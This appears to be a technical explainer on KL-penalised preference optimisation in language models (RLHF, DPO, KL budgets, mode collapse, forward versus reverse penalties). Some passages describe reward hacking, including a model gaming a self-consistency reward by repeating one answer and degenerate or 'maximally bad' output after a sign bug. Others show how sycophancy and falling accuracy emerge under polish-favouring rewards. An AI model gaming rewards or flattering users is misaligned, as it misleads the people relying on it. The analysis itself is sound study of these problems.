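# What KL-regularised preference optimisation constrains and what it leaves unconstrained

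## Background: human comparisons, the reference policy and the penalised objective

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using human judgements about which of several responses is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers that people have written. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation can use the help of people who can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

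In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to the judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Most also subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the language model. The standard way to measure this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. In this field, a *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

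### From choices to a reward

Given the prompt "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", a model might produce two responses, "1889." and "Good question! It opened in 1889, in time for the World's Fair." A human rater reads both and picks one, without giving reasons or scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently and their scores drifted as training went on, so they asked raters to choose the best of four responses instead. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields a choice for every pair in it. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

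With that much disagreement, a model of choice needs some chance in it. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means raters are equally likely to pick either answer. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if raters pick the friendly answer about the Eiffel Tower three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

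A *reward model* is a neural network that produces such scores, including for responses that nobody has compared. Developers usually start with a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the dataset.

That formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the score of both Eiffel Tower answers changes no predicted choice. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can therefore rank the responses to a prompt without establishing how good any of them is. If two responses are both poor, the less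 poor one still scores higher. The zero point of the reward is a convention, and Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses.

The Bradley-Terry model also gives each response a single score for all raters. If raters prefer a flattering response three to one, the gap in scores is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, whether individual raters waver between the two responses or a quarter of them consistently dislike flattery.

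### Distance from the reference policy

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model from which the penalty measures movement. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The KL divergence of the trained policy from it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

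KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Suppose the reference policy gives the friendly answer 25% of the time, the plain one 75% of the time, and nothing else. Training moves the split to 50–50. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.25) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.75) ≈ 0.347 − 0.203 = 0.144 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the average is taken over the reference policy's responses instead, the same pair of distributions gives 0.131. Preference training uses the "reverse" KL, which puts the trained policy first. This divergence stays fairly small when the trained policy drops a response. It is 0.29 nats for a policy that never gives the friendly answer and 1.39 nats for one that never gives the plain answer. But it is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability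 under the reference policy.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They generate a response with the current policy and compare the log probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) under the current policy and the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty is applied at each token and the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response.

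### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The penalty coefficient β works as an exchange rate. With β = 0.5, an extra nat of divergence has to bring at least 0.5 of extra reward to be worth it.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write the KL term as an average log ratio. The objective is then

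E[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β · E[ log( π / (π_ref · e^(r/β)) ) ].

The product π_ref · e^(r/β) does not sum to one over the responses, so divide it by its sum, Z, and call the result π*. The objective turns into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

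The policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference", so the reweighting can be called the *reward tilt*. Because the reweighting is multiplicative, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes the same point about image generators, to which the same algebra applies.

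For the Eiffel Tower answers the reward gap was ln 3. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of the friendly answer by e^(ln 3/0.5) = 9, from 1:3 to 3:1, which raises its probability from 25% to 75%. If the plain answer has reward zero, the objective at that point is 0.55. It would be 0.48 at 50% and 0.41 at 100%, because moving from 75% to 100% increases the divergence penalty by more than it increases the expected reward. A larger coefficient, β = 1, puts the optimum at 50%. With β = 0.1 the optimum is above 99.99%, even though raters preferred the friendly answer by only three to one.

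Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, when β = 1, multiplying the prior odds of 1:3 by the raters' evidence of 3:1 gives even posterior odds. Setting β = 0.5 amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and β = 0.1 to counting it ten times.

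On this Bayesian reading, the penalty is part of the definition of the target. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal policy always gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Someone who asks for a date may well want the single best answer every time. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for this in translation and summarisation, but add that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty. They also say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β, and that their argument takes the reward model as given. This last limit is the serious one here, because the reward model supplies the evidence for the posterior, so its errors carry over.

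### Ways of approaching the optimum

The formula for π* is exact but hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. Developers have several ways to work around this.

*On-policy training* samples responses from the current model, scores them, adjusts the model slightly towards those with higher penalised reward, and repeats with fresh samples. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A recent example is the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), which scores the policy's responses with a publicly available reward model and deducts for length. *Best-of-N* leaves the model's weights unchanged. It samples N responses to each prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, so every query requires N generations.

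*Offline training* works from a fixed set of comparisons and samples nothing new. Its best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by running the formula for the optimum backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels:

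P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) )

Here the probability of a human choice depends only on the two policies, so we can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. We do this by minimising −log σ of the same expression, with the chosen response as a and the rejected one as b. Each training step raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. On the Eiffel Tower data, with β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the friendly answer has a probability of 75%, the same probability as before.

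Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a task with a known reward, in which the model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. DPO reached higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. However, the equivalence behind DPO applies to the exact optimum and can fail for responses that the preference comparisons do not cover.

The word "offline" has a second meaning in the older literature. Ziegler and colleagues use it for runs in which humans compared only the original model's responses. The policy in those runs still learned from its own fresh samples, so the training would now be called on-policy.

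### Why developers add the penalty

One reason for the penalty is to keep the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without it to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model produced the same continuation for three unrelated passages, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for such output corresponds to 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for variety only produced more varied gibberish. In their main experiments, raters judged only style, and they relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

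Another purpose of the KL penalty is to retain abilities. The reference policy can do many things that the comparisons don't cover, and a policy that stays close to it is more likely to keep these abilities, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this. The first models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had a KL penalty on every token and still got worse on public language benchmarks, so the researchers mixed pretraining updates into the training.

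The third reason for the penalty is that the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and may be badly wrong about others. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. They and others want to avoid *overoptimisation*, in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Some researchers still adapt the coefficient, as in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which does so to keep the divergence below a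 ceiling. A small fixed β is now more common. The PPO runs in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) use 0.001, while Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their DPO experiments and 0.5 for summarisation.

These figures are hard to compare, because doubling both every reward and β leaves the optimum unchanged. A very small coefficient is also a poor guide to how far a model will move in practice. At the optimum, β = 0.001 would multiply the odds in the Eiffel Tower example by 3 to the power of 1,000. A run of about 420 updates, as in the PPO experiments just mentioned, probably stops well before that point, so the number and size of the updates also limit how far the model moves.

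Many developers now drop the penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Lambert's examples include the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero. His explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. That explanation does not apply to a reward fitted to human choices.

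### Distance and direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as controlling "how far" the policy moves from the reference, but not "which directions" it takes. In the Eiffel Tower example, raising the probability of the friendly answer from 25% to 50% and cutting it from 25% to 5% both give a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, so only the reward distinguishes the two changes.

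Ziegler and colleagues once made a code change that accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then favoured the continuations that raters liked least, while still holding the model to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. By the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote only such text, however innocent the opening passage. The text was fluent, and they called it "maximally bad output".

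A bug of that kind is easy to spot afterwards. A slight rise or fall in how many dates a model gets right is harder to notice when the model stays fluent and becomes friendlier. If the starting probabilities are the same, moving a tenth of the model's answers from "1889" to "1887" adds the same divergence as moving a tenth from plain to friendly. A limit on how far the model may move from where it started therefore doesn't by itself determine which of its behaviours change.

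## How much change a KL budget allows

The *KL budget* of a training run is how much KL divergence from the reference policy it uses or may use. With a budget of zero, the model cannot change. A small budget limits how much any property of the responses can change, whatever the reward model scores highly. These limits apply to averages, though, and some important changes stay well within them.

### What a small divergence guarantees

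A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The divergence splits up in the same way, which is called the chain rule:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t, and the average is over beginnings written by the trained policy. The divergence for a whole response is therefore the sum of its next-token divergences. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed on one of their tasks would average 0.2 nats per token in a 50-token response and 0.02 in a 500-token one. Some papers report KL per token and others per response, so readers need the response length to compare their figures.

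Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on behaviour. Take any score f between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a response contains a factual error and 0 if it doesn't. Then

|E_π[f] − E_ref[f]| ≤ √(KL/2).

If the divergence per response is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality prevents the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 from moving by more than 0.1, so an error rate of 10% can't rise above 20%. This bound is sometimes nearly exact. Raising the probability of the friendly Eiffel Tower answer from 25% to 50% requires 0.144 nats, for which the bound is 27 percentage points. But the bound grows with the budget and reaches 1 at 2 nats, where it no longer rules out any change. A run at 0.01 nats per token passes that point once its responses are longer than 200 tokens.

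The rule that responses with zero reference probability stay at zero excludes less than it seems to, because language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Very improbable responses are allowed, and the divergence needed to raise one to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of its improbability. If the reference policy gives each token of a particular 100-token passage a 37% chance, the passage's total probability is about e^(−100), so nobody would ever see it. Raising it to 1% of all answers adds 0.94 nats of divergence. On-policy training would have to sample the passage before it could reinforce it, which in practice is a much tighter limit than the divergence.

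### The cost of changing a behaviour's rate

Sort all responses into those that show some behaviour and those that don't. Let p be the behaviour's rate under the reference policy and q its rate after training. By the data-processing inequality, lumping responses together can never increase a divergence, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The two sides are equal when training doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group. The reward tilt meets this condition if the reward depends only on the behaviour in question. The right-hand side is therefore the minimum KL divergence needed for the change, and training can achieve that minimum.

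| Change in the model's responses | Lowest cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Dangerous dosage advice, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.036 |
| Factual errors, from 10% to 20% | 0.044 |
| Admitting uncertainty, from 5% to never | 0.051 |
| Bulleted formatting, from 50% to 95% | 0.49 |

A hundredfold increase in dangerous advice adds about a fourteenth as much to the KL divergence as a habit of using bullet points. If the four behaviours occur independently, the changes together add 0.63 nats, mostly from the formatting. A developer who saw this total and noticed the bullet points might think the bullet points accounted for it.

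Multiplying the rate of a rare behaviour takes little KL, but raising a rate from 1% to 2% still takes about twenty times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The penalty therefore limits how common a rare behaviour can become. The 0.49 nats used for the bullet points would raise the dangerous advice from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 8.5%. For a serious error, however, 1 in 100 may already be far too often. In a million conversations, that rate would produce 10,000 cases instead of 100.

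The formula contains p and q and nothing else, so it has no term for how much a change matters.

### A few prompts or a few tokens

The penalised objective also averages over prompts. A policy that matches the reference on 99% of prompts and diverges from it by 10 nats on the rest has an average divergence of 0.1 nats. On those remaining prompts, the policy could always give a response that the reference gives once in 22,000 attempts. A log that records only the average would look much the same for a policy that diverged by 0.1 nats on every prompt.

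A large change at one token can also add little to a response's average KL per token. If a model writing a 500-token biography gives the right year of birth nine times out of ten, reversing those odds at that one position adds 1.76 nats, or 0.0035 per token. A change of tone usually affects many tokens, and by the chain rule each of them adds to the total KL.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this difference. It trains a model without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. The model can earn that reward by giving the same answer to every problem, which adds little KL divergence because it changes so few tokens. The paper proposes removing both the reward signal and the penalty from the answer tokens, so that training changes only the reasoning. The model could then force agreement only by corrupting its reasoning. The proof assumes that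 this requires deviating at a constant fraction of positions, so the KL divergence grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. It doesn't show that every bad line of reasoning needs so many unusual tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examined which tokens reinforcement learning changes. The team took mathematical answers written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained and original models' next-token distributions at each position. The distributions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at over 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL. On average, the differences were largest at the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end.

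To test whether those few positions mattered, the team let the original model write and replaced its token with one from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed strongly. For SimpleRL, about 38 replacements per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%. Most of these tokens looked reasonable in context. *FIPO* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, along with the argument that standard measures such as KL divergence fail to locate the changes.

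These models learned from verifiable rewards rather than human preferences, so the percentages may not carry over to preference optimisation. The DAPO model also had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why its changes were concentrated at few positions. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed ln 2, so a very large shift at one token counts for less than it would in a KL budget. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions, which suggests that the pattern depends on the training signal. A reward for warmth or formatting could well change more positions too. Still, the swaps show that whether an answer is right can depend on a few dozen ordinary-looking tokens.

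### Small steps

When the policy has moved only a little, the divergence takes a simpler form:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ ½ · Var[ ln(π/π_ref) ]

When the new policy is close to the reference policy π_ref, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of the change in log-probability. The new policy can be written as π_ref · e^g, rescaled to sum to one, with g small. If E and Var are taken under π_ref, the average of g under the new policy is about E[g] + Var(g), and the logarithm of the rescaling constant is about E[g] + ½Var(g). The divergence is the average minus the logarithm, or about ½Var(g). The change in log-probability differs from g only by a constant, so it has the same variance.

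Raising the probability of the friendly answer from 25% to 30% requires a KL divergence of 0.0064 nats, and the approximation gives 0.0059. Raising it from 25% to 50% requires 0.144 nats, but the approximation gives 0.113, so it is already somewhat rough for a change of that size.

Because variance is quadratic, halving the step away from the reference policy quarters the KL divergence, so the first small steps use almost none of the budget. For the reward tilt, g is r/β, so the divergence is about Var(r)/(2β²) and the expected reward rises by about Var(r)/β. The gain in reward is therefore roughly the standard deviation of the reward times √(2·KL). With rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats gives a gain of 0.2, and doubling the gain takes 0.08 nats.

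A version of this approximation is also used as a training loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studies the term ½(ln π/π_ref)², averaged over the policy's own responses. This term is a biased estimate of the divergence, but the paper proves that with fresh samples its gradient is exactly that of the reverse KL penalty. The plain log ratio is an unbiased estimate, but differentiating it directly as a loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it imposes no penalty.

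### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Since the reference policy usually gives varied answers, one might expect a penalty for leaving it to keep them varied. The optimum from the previous section allows an exact test. For any two responses to the same prompt,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] · e^(Δ/β), where Δ = r(a) − r(b).

Suppose someone asks for a cat's name, and the reference policy suggests Luna fifteen times as often as Marmalade. If the two names have equal rewards, the penalty preserves this fifteen-to-one ratio for every value of β. Now suppose the reward model scores Luna 0.1 higher for no good reason. The ratio grows by a factor of 2.7 with β = 0.1, 148 with β = 0.02, and about 10⁴³ with β = 0.001. A learned reward rarely gives two good answers the same score, so a small β makes the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring one, even when the difference is tiny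 or an error.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that mode collapse, where a model concentrates on one kind of answer when several are good, is often a correct solution to the stated problem. They also show how β sets the trade-off between an answer's reward and its probability under the reference model. In one simulation, a common answer had reward 0.75 and a rarer one had reward 1. They calculated from the two reference probabilities that the optimum should switch from the common answer to the rarer one at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

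They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. For values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. Under the formula for the optimum, equal rewards should leave the original ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, so the formula explains neither the extent of the collapse nor the runs that settled on 2. Something about the path of training must also be responsible.

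Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a plausible mechanism. In plain gradient ascent on expected reward, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose 1 and 2 are both correct answers, and a model gives 1 in 60% of cases, 2 in 20%, and a wrong answer in the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the push on 1 is 0.12 and the push on 2 is 0.04. The more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although the two are equally good. Their theorem covers the objective without a penalty, and they write that a KL term "merely opposes this pressure". That is fair for a run with a very small β, but a penalised objective has a definite optimum, and enough training with a larger β would bring the ratio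 between the two correct answers back towards its value at that optimum.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer network to find paths through a graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Adding the penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. The network is tiny, but the formula implies the same trade-off, since a stronger pull towards the reference policy preserves both its alternatives and some of its mistakes.

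*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But the theorem still allows a response to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is so low that no user will ever see it.

Changing the reward is a more direct way to get variety. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good but rare responses that exactly offsets their lower reference probability, so the optimum gives all good responses equal weight. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The effect was smaller on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. Ordinary training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, an on-policy method that compares several responses to the same prompt) barely changed the number of distinct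 kinds of answer, from 4.01 to 3.96. The modified reward raised it to between 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25, but didn't improve the diversity of meaning.

### Reverse and forward KL

Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a distribution fitted with it may miss some of the target's peaks. They call forward KL "mass-covering" because it penalises leaving any peak out. These labels alone don't show that a forward penalty would keep a language model diverse.

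For small steps there is hardly any difference, since both directions reduce to the same ½Var. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) compares the two penalties with a similar expansion. For larger moves they lead to different optima. GX-Chen and colleagues give the one for the forward penalty as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio here too. For the Eiffel Tower answers, with a reward gap of ln 3 in favour of the friendly one, the plain answer starts at 75% and ends up as follows:

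| β | Plain answer, reverse penalty | Plain answer, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.07% |

At small β, the less-favoured answer keeps a much larger share under the forward penalty than under the reverse one. As β shrinks, its share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, under a forward penalty, all strategies except the best one together keep at most β/Δ times their original share, where Δ is the smallest reward gap. To push the plain answer below 1%, the gap has to be about 75 times β with a forward penalty and 5.7 times β with a reverse one. GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion that diversity depends mainly on β and the rewards holds, but when β is small, the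 direction of the penalty matters more than their summary suggests.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute mode collapse to reverse KL and recommend approximating forward KL instead, but they mean the divergence between the policy and a target built from the rewards, not between the policy and the reference. By their account, the target in standard training without an entropy bonus is the single best response, so a policy that covered the whole target would still produce only that response. Their method sets a broader target, in which each of a group of sampled responses gets a share that grows with its reward. It raised solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. This improvement is evidence for the broader target, but it doesn't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the divergence's direction.

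More variety isn't always useful, either. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than the task needed. Forward KL is also harder to use in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that its average needs responses from the reference policy, while on-policy training samples from the current one.

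Some developers, however, may be using a forward penalty without intending to. The usual GRPO code estimates the reverse KL with a formula that is accurate on average but has the wrong gradient. A correct reverse penalty pulls a response back with a strength of ln(π/π_ref). Liu and colleagues show that the strength in GRPO is 1 − π_ref/π, which can never exceed 1. For a response that has become 100 times as likely, the correct strength is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, GRPO's penalty has exactly the gradient of the forward KL. So when training makes a rare behaviour much more common, the penalty pulls it back less strongly than the stated objective implies.

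### Dropping the penalty and resetting the reference

Developers of reasoning models instead complain that the penalty holds the model back. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it. The paper argues briefly that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without taking it far from where it started, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

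DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic GRPO run. The gain can't be attributed to dropping the penalty, because the published breakdown credits five other changes and doesn't include a test of this one. DAPO still limits each update by no longer rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds 28%. But this limit is relative to the previous version of the model, not the original, so increases can compound. Nineteen increases of 28% in a row make a token about a hundred times as likely.

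*APO* (2025) tested removing the KL penalty on an image-and-text model. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics benchmark at most points in training, but it scored consistently worse on general benchmarks. The reward covered only the reasoning tasks, so nothing else in the objective protected the model's other abilities.

One compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which does this. With a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model being trained, and restarts the optimiser.

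*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, applies the same technique to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.0001. It argues that dropping the penalty suits models fresh from pretraining, but that models that can already reason coherently benefit from staying near a reference. The developers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the first run became unstable, a reset with otherwise unchanged settings let the scores rise again. They also attribute a recovery in coding performance to a reset, but a reset restarts the optimiser too, so it's hard to say how much the new reference contributed.

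After a reset, the penalty applies to divergence from the new reference rather than from the original model. If every stage reaches its optimum with the same reward, each one multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so k stages produce the same model as a single stage with coefficient β/k. In the Eiffel Tower example with β = 0.5, the first stage raises the probability of the friendly answer from 25% to 75%, and the second raises it to 96%. The divergences recorded for the two stages are 0.55 and 0.17 nats, which add up to 0.72, but the final model's divergence from the original is 1.19 nats. Measuring the total change therefore requires a direct comparison with the original model. The same comparison is needed for *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), in which the reference is a moving average of the model's recent versions and so follows it continuously.

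Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, but Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, tested both programming and dialogue, using a learned reward model for dialogue. With a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then suddenly dropped as the divergence shot up and the output degenerated. Their alternative has the original model correct each response as lightly as possible and trains the new model towards the corrected version, so a response without faults is almost unconstrained. With this method, the reward kept rising and training stayed stable. On dialogue, though, the curves show scores from the same reward model that was used in training, so we can't tell from them whether the answers got better.

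## What sets the direction of change

If training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective, we can calculate in advance which way a behaviour will move. The KL divergence alone doesn't show this direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They use it to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, but it holds for any property of a response that can be scored.

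### The covariance formula

Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be the score for some behaviour, for instance 1 if response y is accurate and 0 if it isn't. Write w for the weight e^(r/β). The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by w and divides by Z, and Z is simply the average of w under the reference policy. After training, the average of g is therefore

E_π*[g] = E_ref[g·w] / Z.

Now subtract the old average. Since E_ref[w] = Z, we can write it as E_ref[g]·E_ref[w] / Z, which gives

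E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = ( E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w] ) / Z = Cov_ref(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Because Z is always positive, the sign of the covariance sets the direction of change. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the behaviour tends to occur with large values of e^(r/β) among the reference policy's own responses. It becomes less common when the covariance is negative, meaning that it tends to occur with small values.

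When β is large compared with the rewards, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β.

In this weak-training case β only divides the result. The penalty determines how large the change is, and the reward determines its direction. Putting r itself in place of g gives Var(r)/β, the gain in reward from the previous section. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so in their paper a larger β means stronger training.)

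### Accuracy and polish

Suppose a model answers a factual question. Under the reference policy, 60% of its responses are accurate and 50% are polished, meaning fluent, confident and well laid out. Raters had no way to express a preference about accuracy in the comparisons, so the reward model gives polished responses 1 and plain ones 0, regardless of accuracy. With β = 0.5, a polished response gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and a plain one gets 1, so Z is 4.19.

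Training raises the share of polished responses from 50% to 88%, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference policy. If accuracy and polish are independent under the reference policy, their covariance is zero and accuracy stays at 60%.

Now suppose plain answers are accurate more often than polished ones: 40% of all responses are accurate and plain, 20% accurate and polished, 10% inaccurate and plain, and 30% inaccurate and polished. Overall, 60% are still accurate and 50% polished. The average of g·w is now 0.40 + 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.88, so the covariance is 1.88 − 0.60 × 4.19 = −0.64, and dividing by Z gives a change of −0.15. Accuracy falls to about 45%, although the reward contains no term for it.

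| Accuracy of polished answers | Accuracy of plain answers | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

All three rows have the same reward, β, rise in polish and KL divergence (0.33 nats). A developer watching the reward and the divergence during training would see identical curves for all three.

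Training changes the proportions of polished and plain answers, but not the accuracy of either kind. Overall accuracy in the second row therefore can't fall below 40%, however small β becomes. Best-of-N has a similar effect. Sampling three responses and returning a polished one if there is any gives 87.5% polished answers and 45% accuracy.

The weak-training formula predicts a fall of 0.10/0.5 = 20 percentage points for the second row, which is in the right direction but too large. With β = 5, it predicts a fall of 2.0 points, and the exact fall is 1.99.

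An extra reward of just 0.31 for accurate answers would have kept accuracy at 60%. A gap of 0.31 means that raters choose the accurate answer over an equally polished inaccurate one 58% of the time. So raters only need to be somewhat better than chance at spotting errors for accuracy to hold up.

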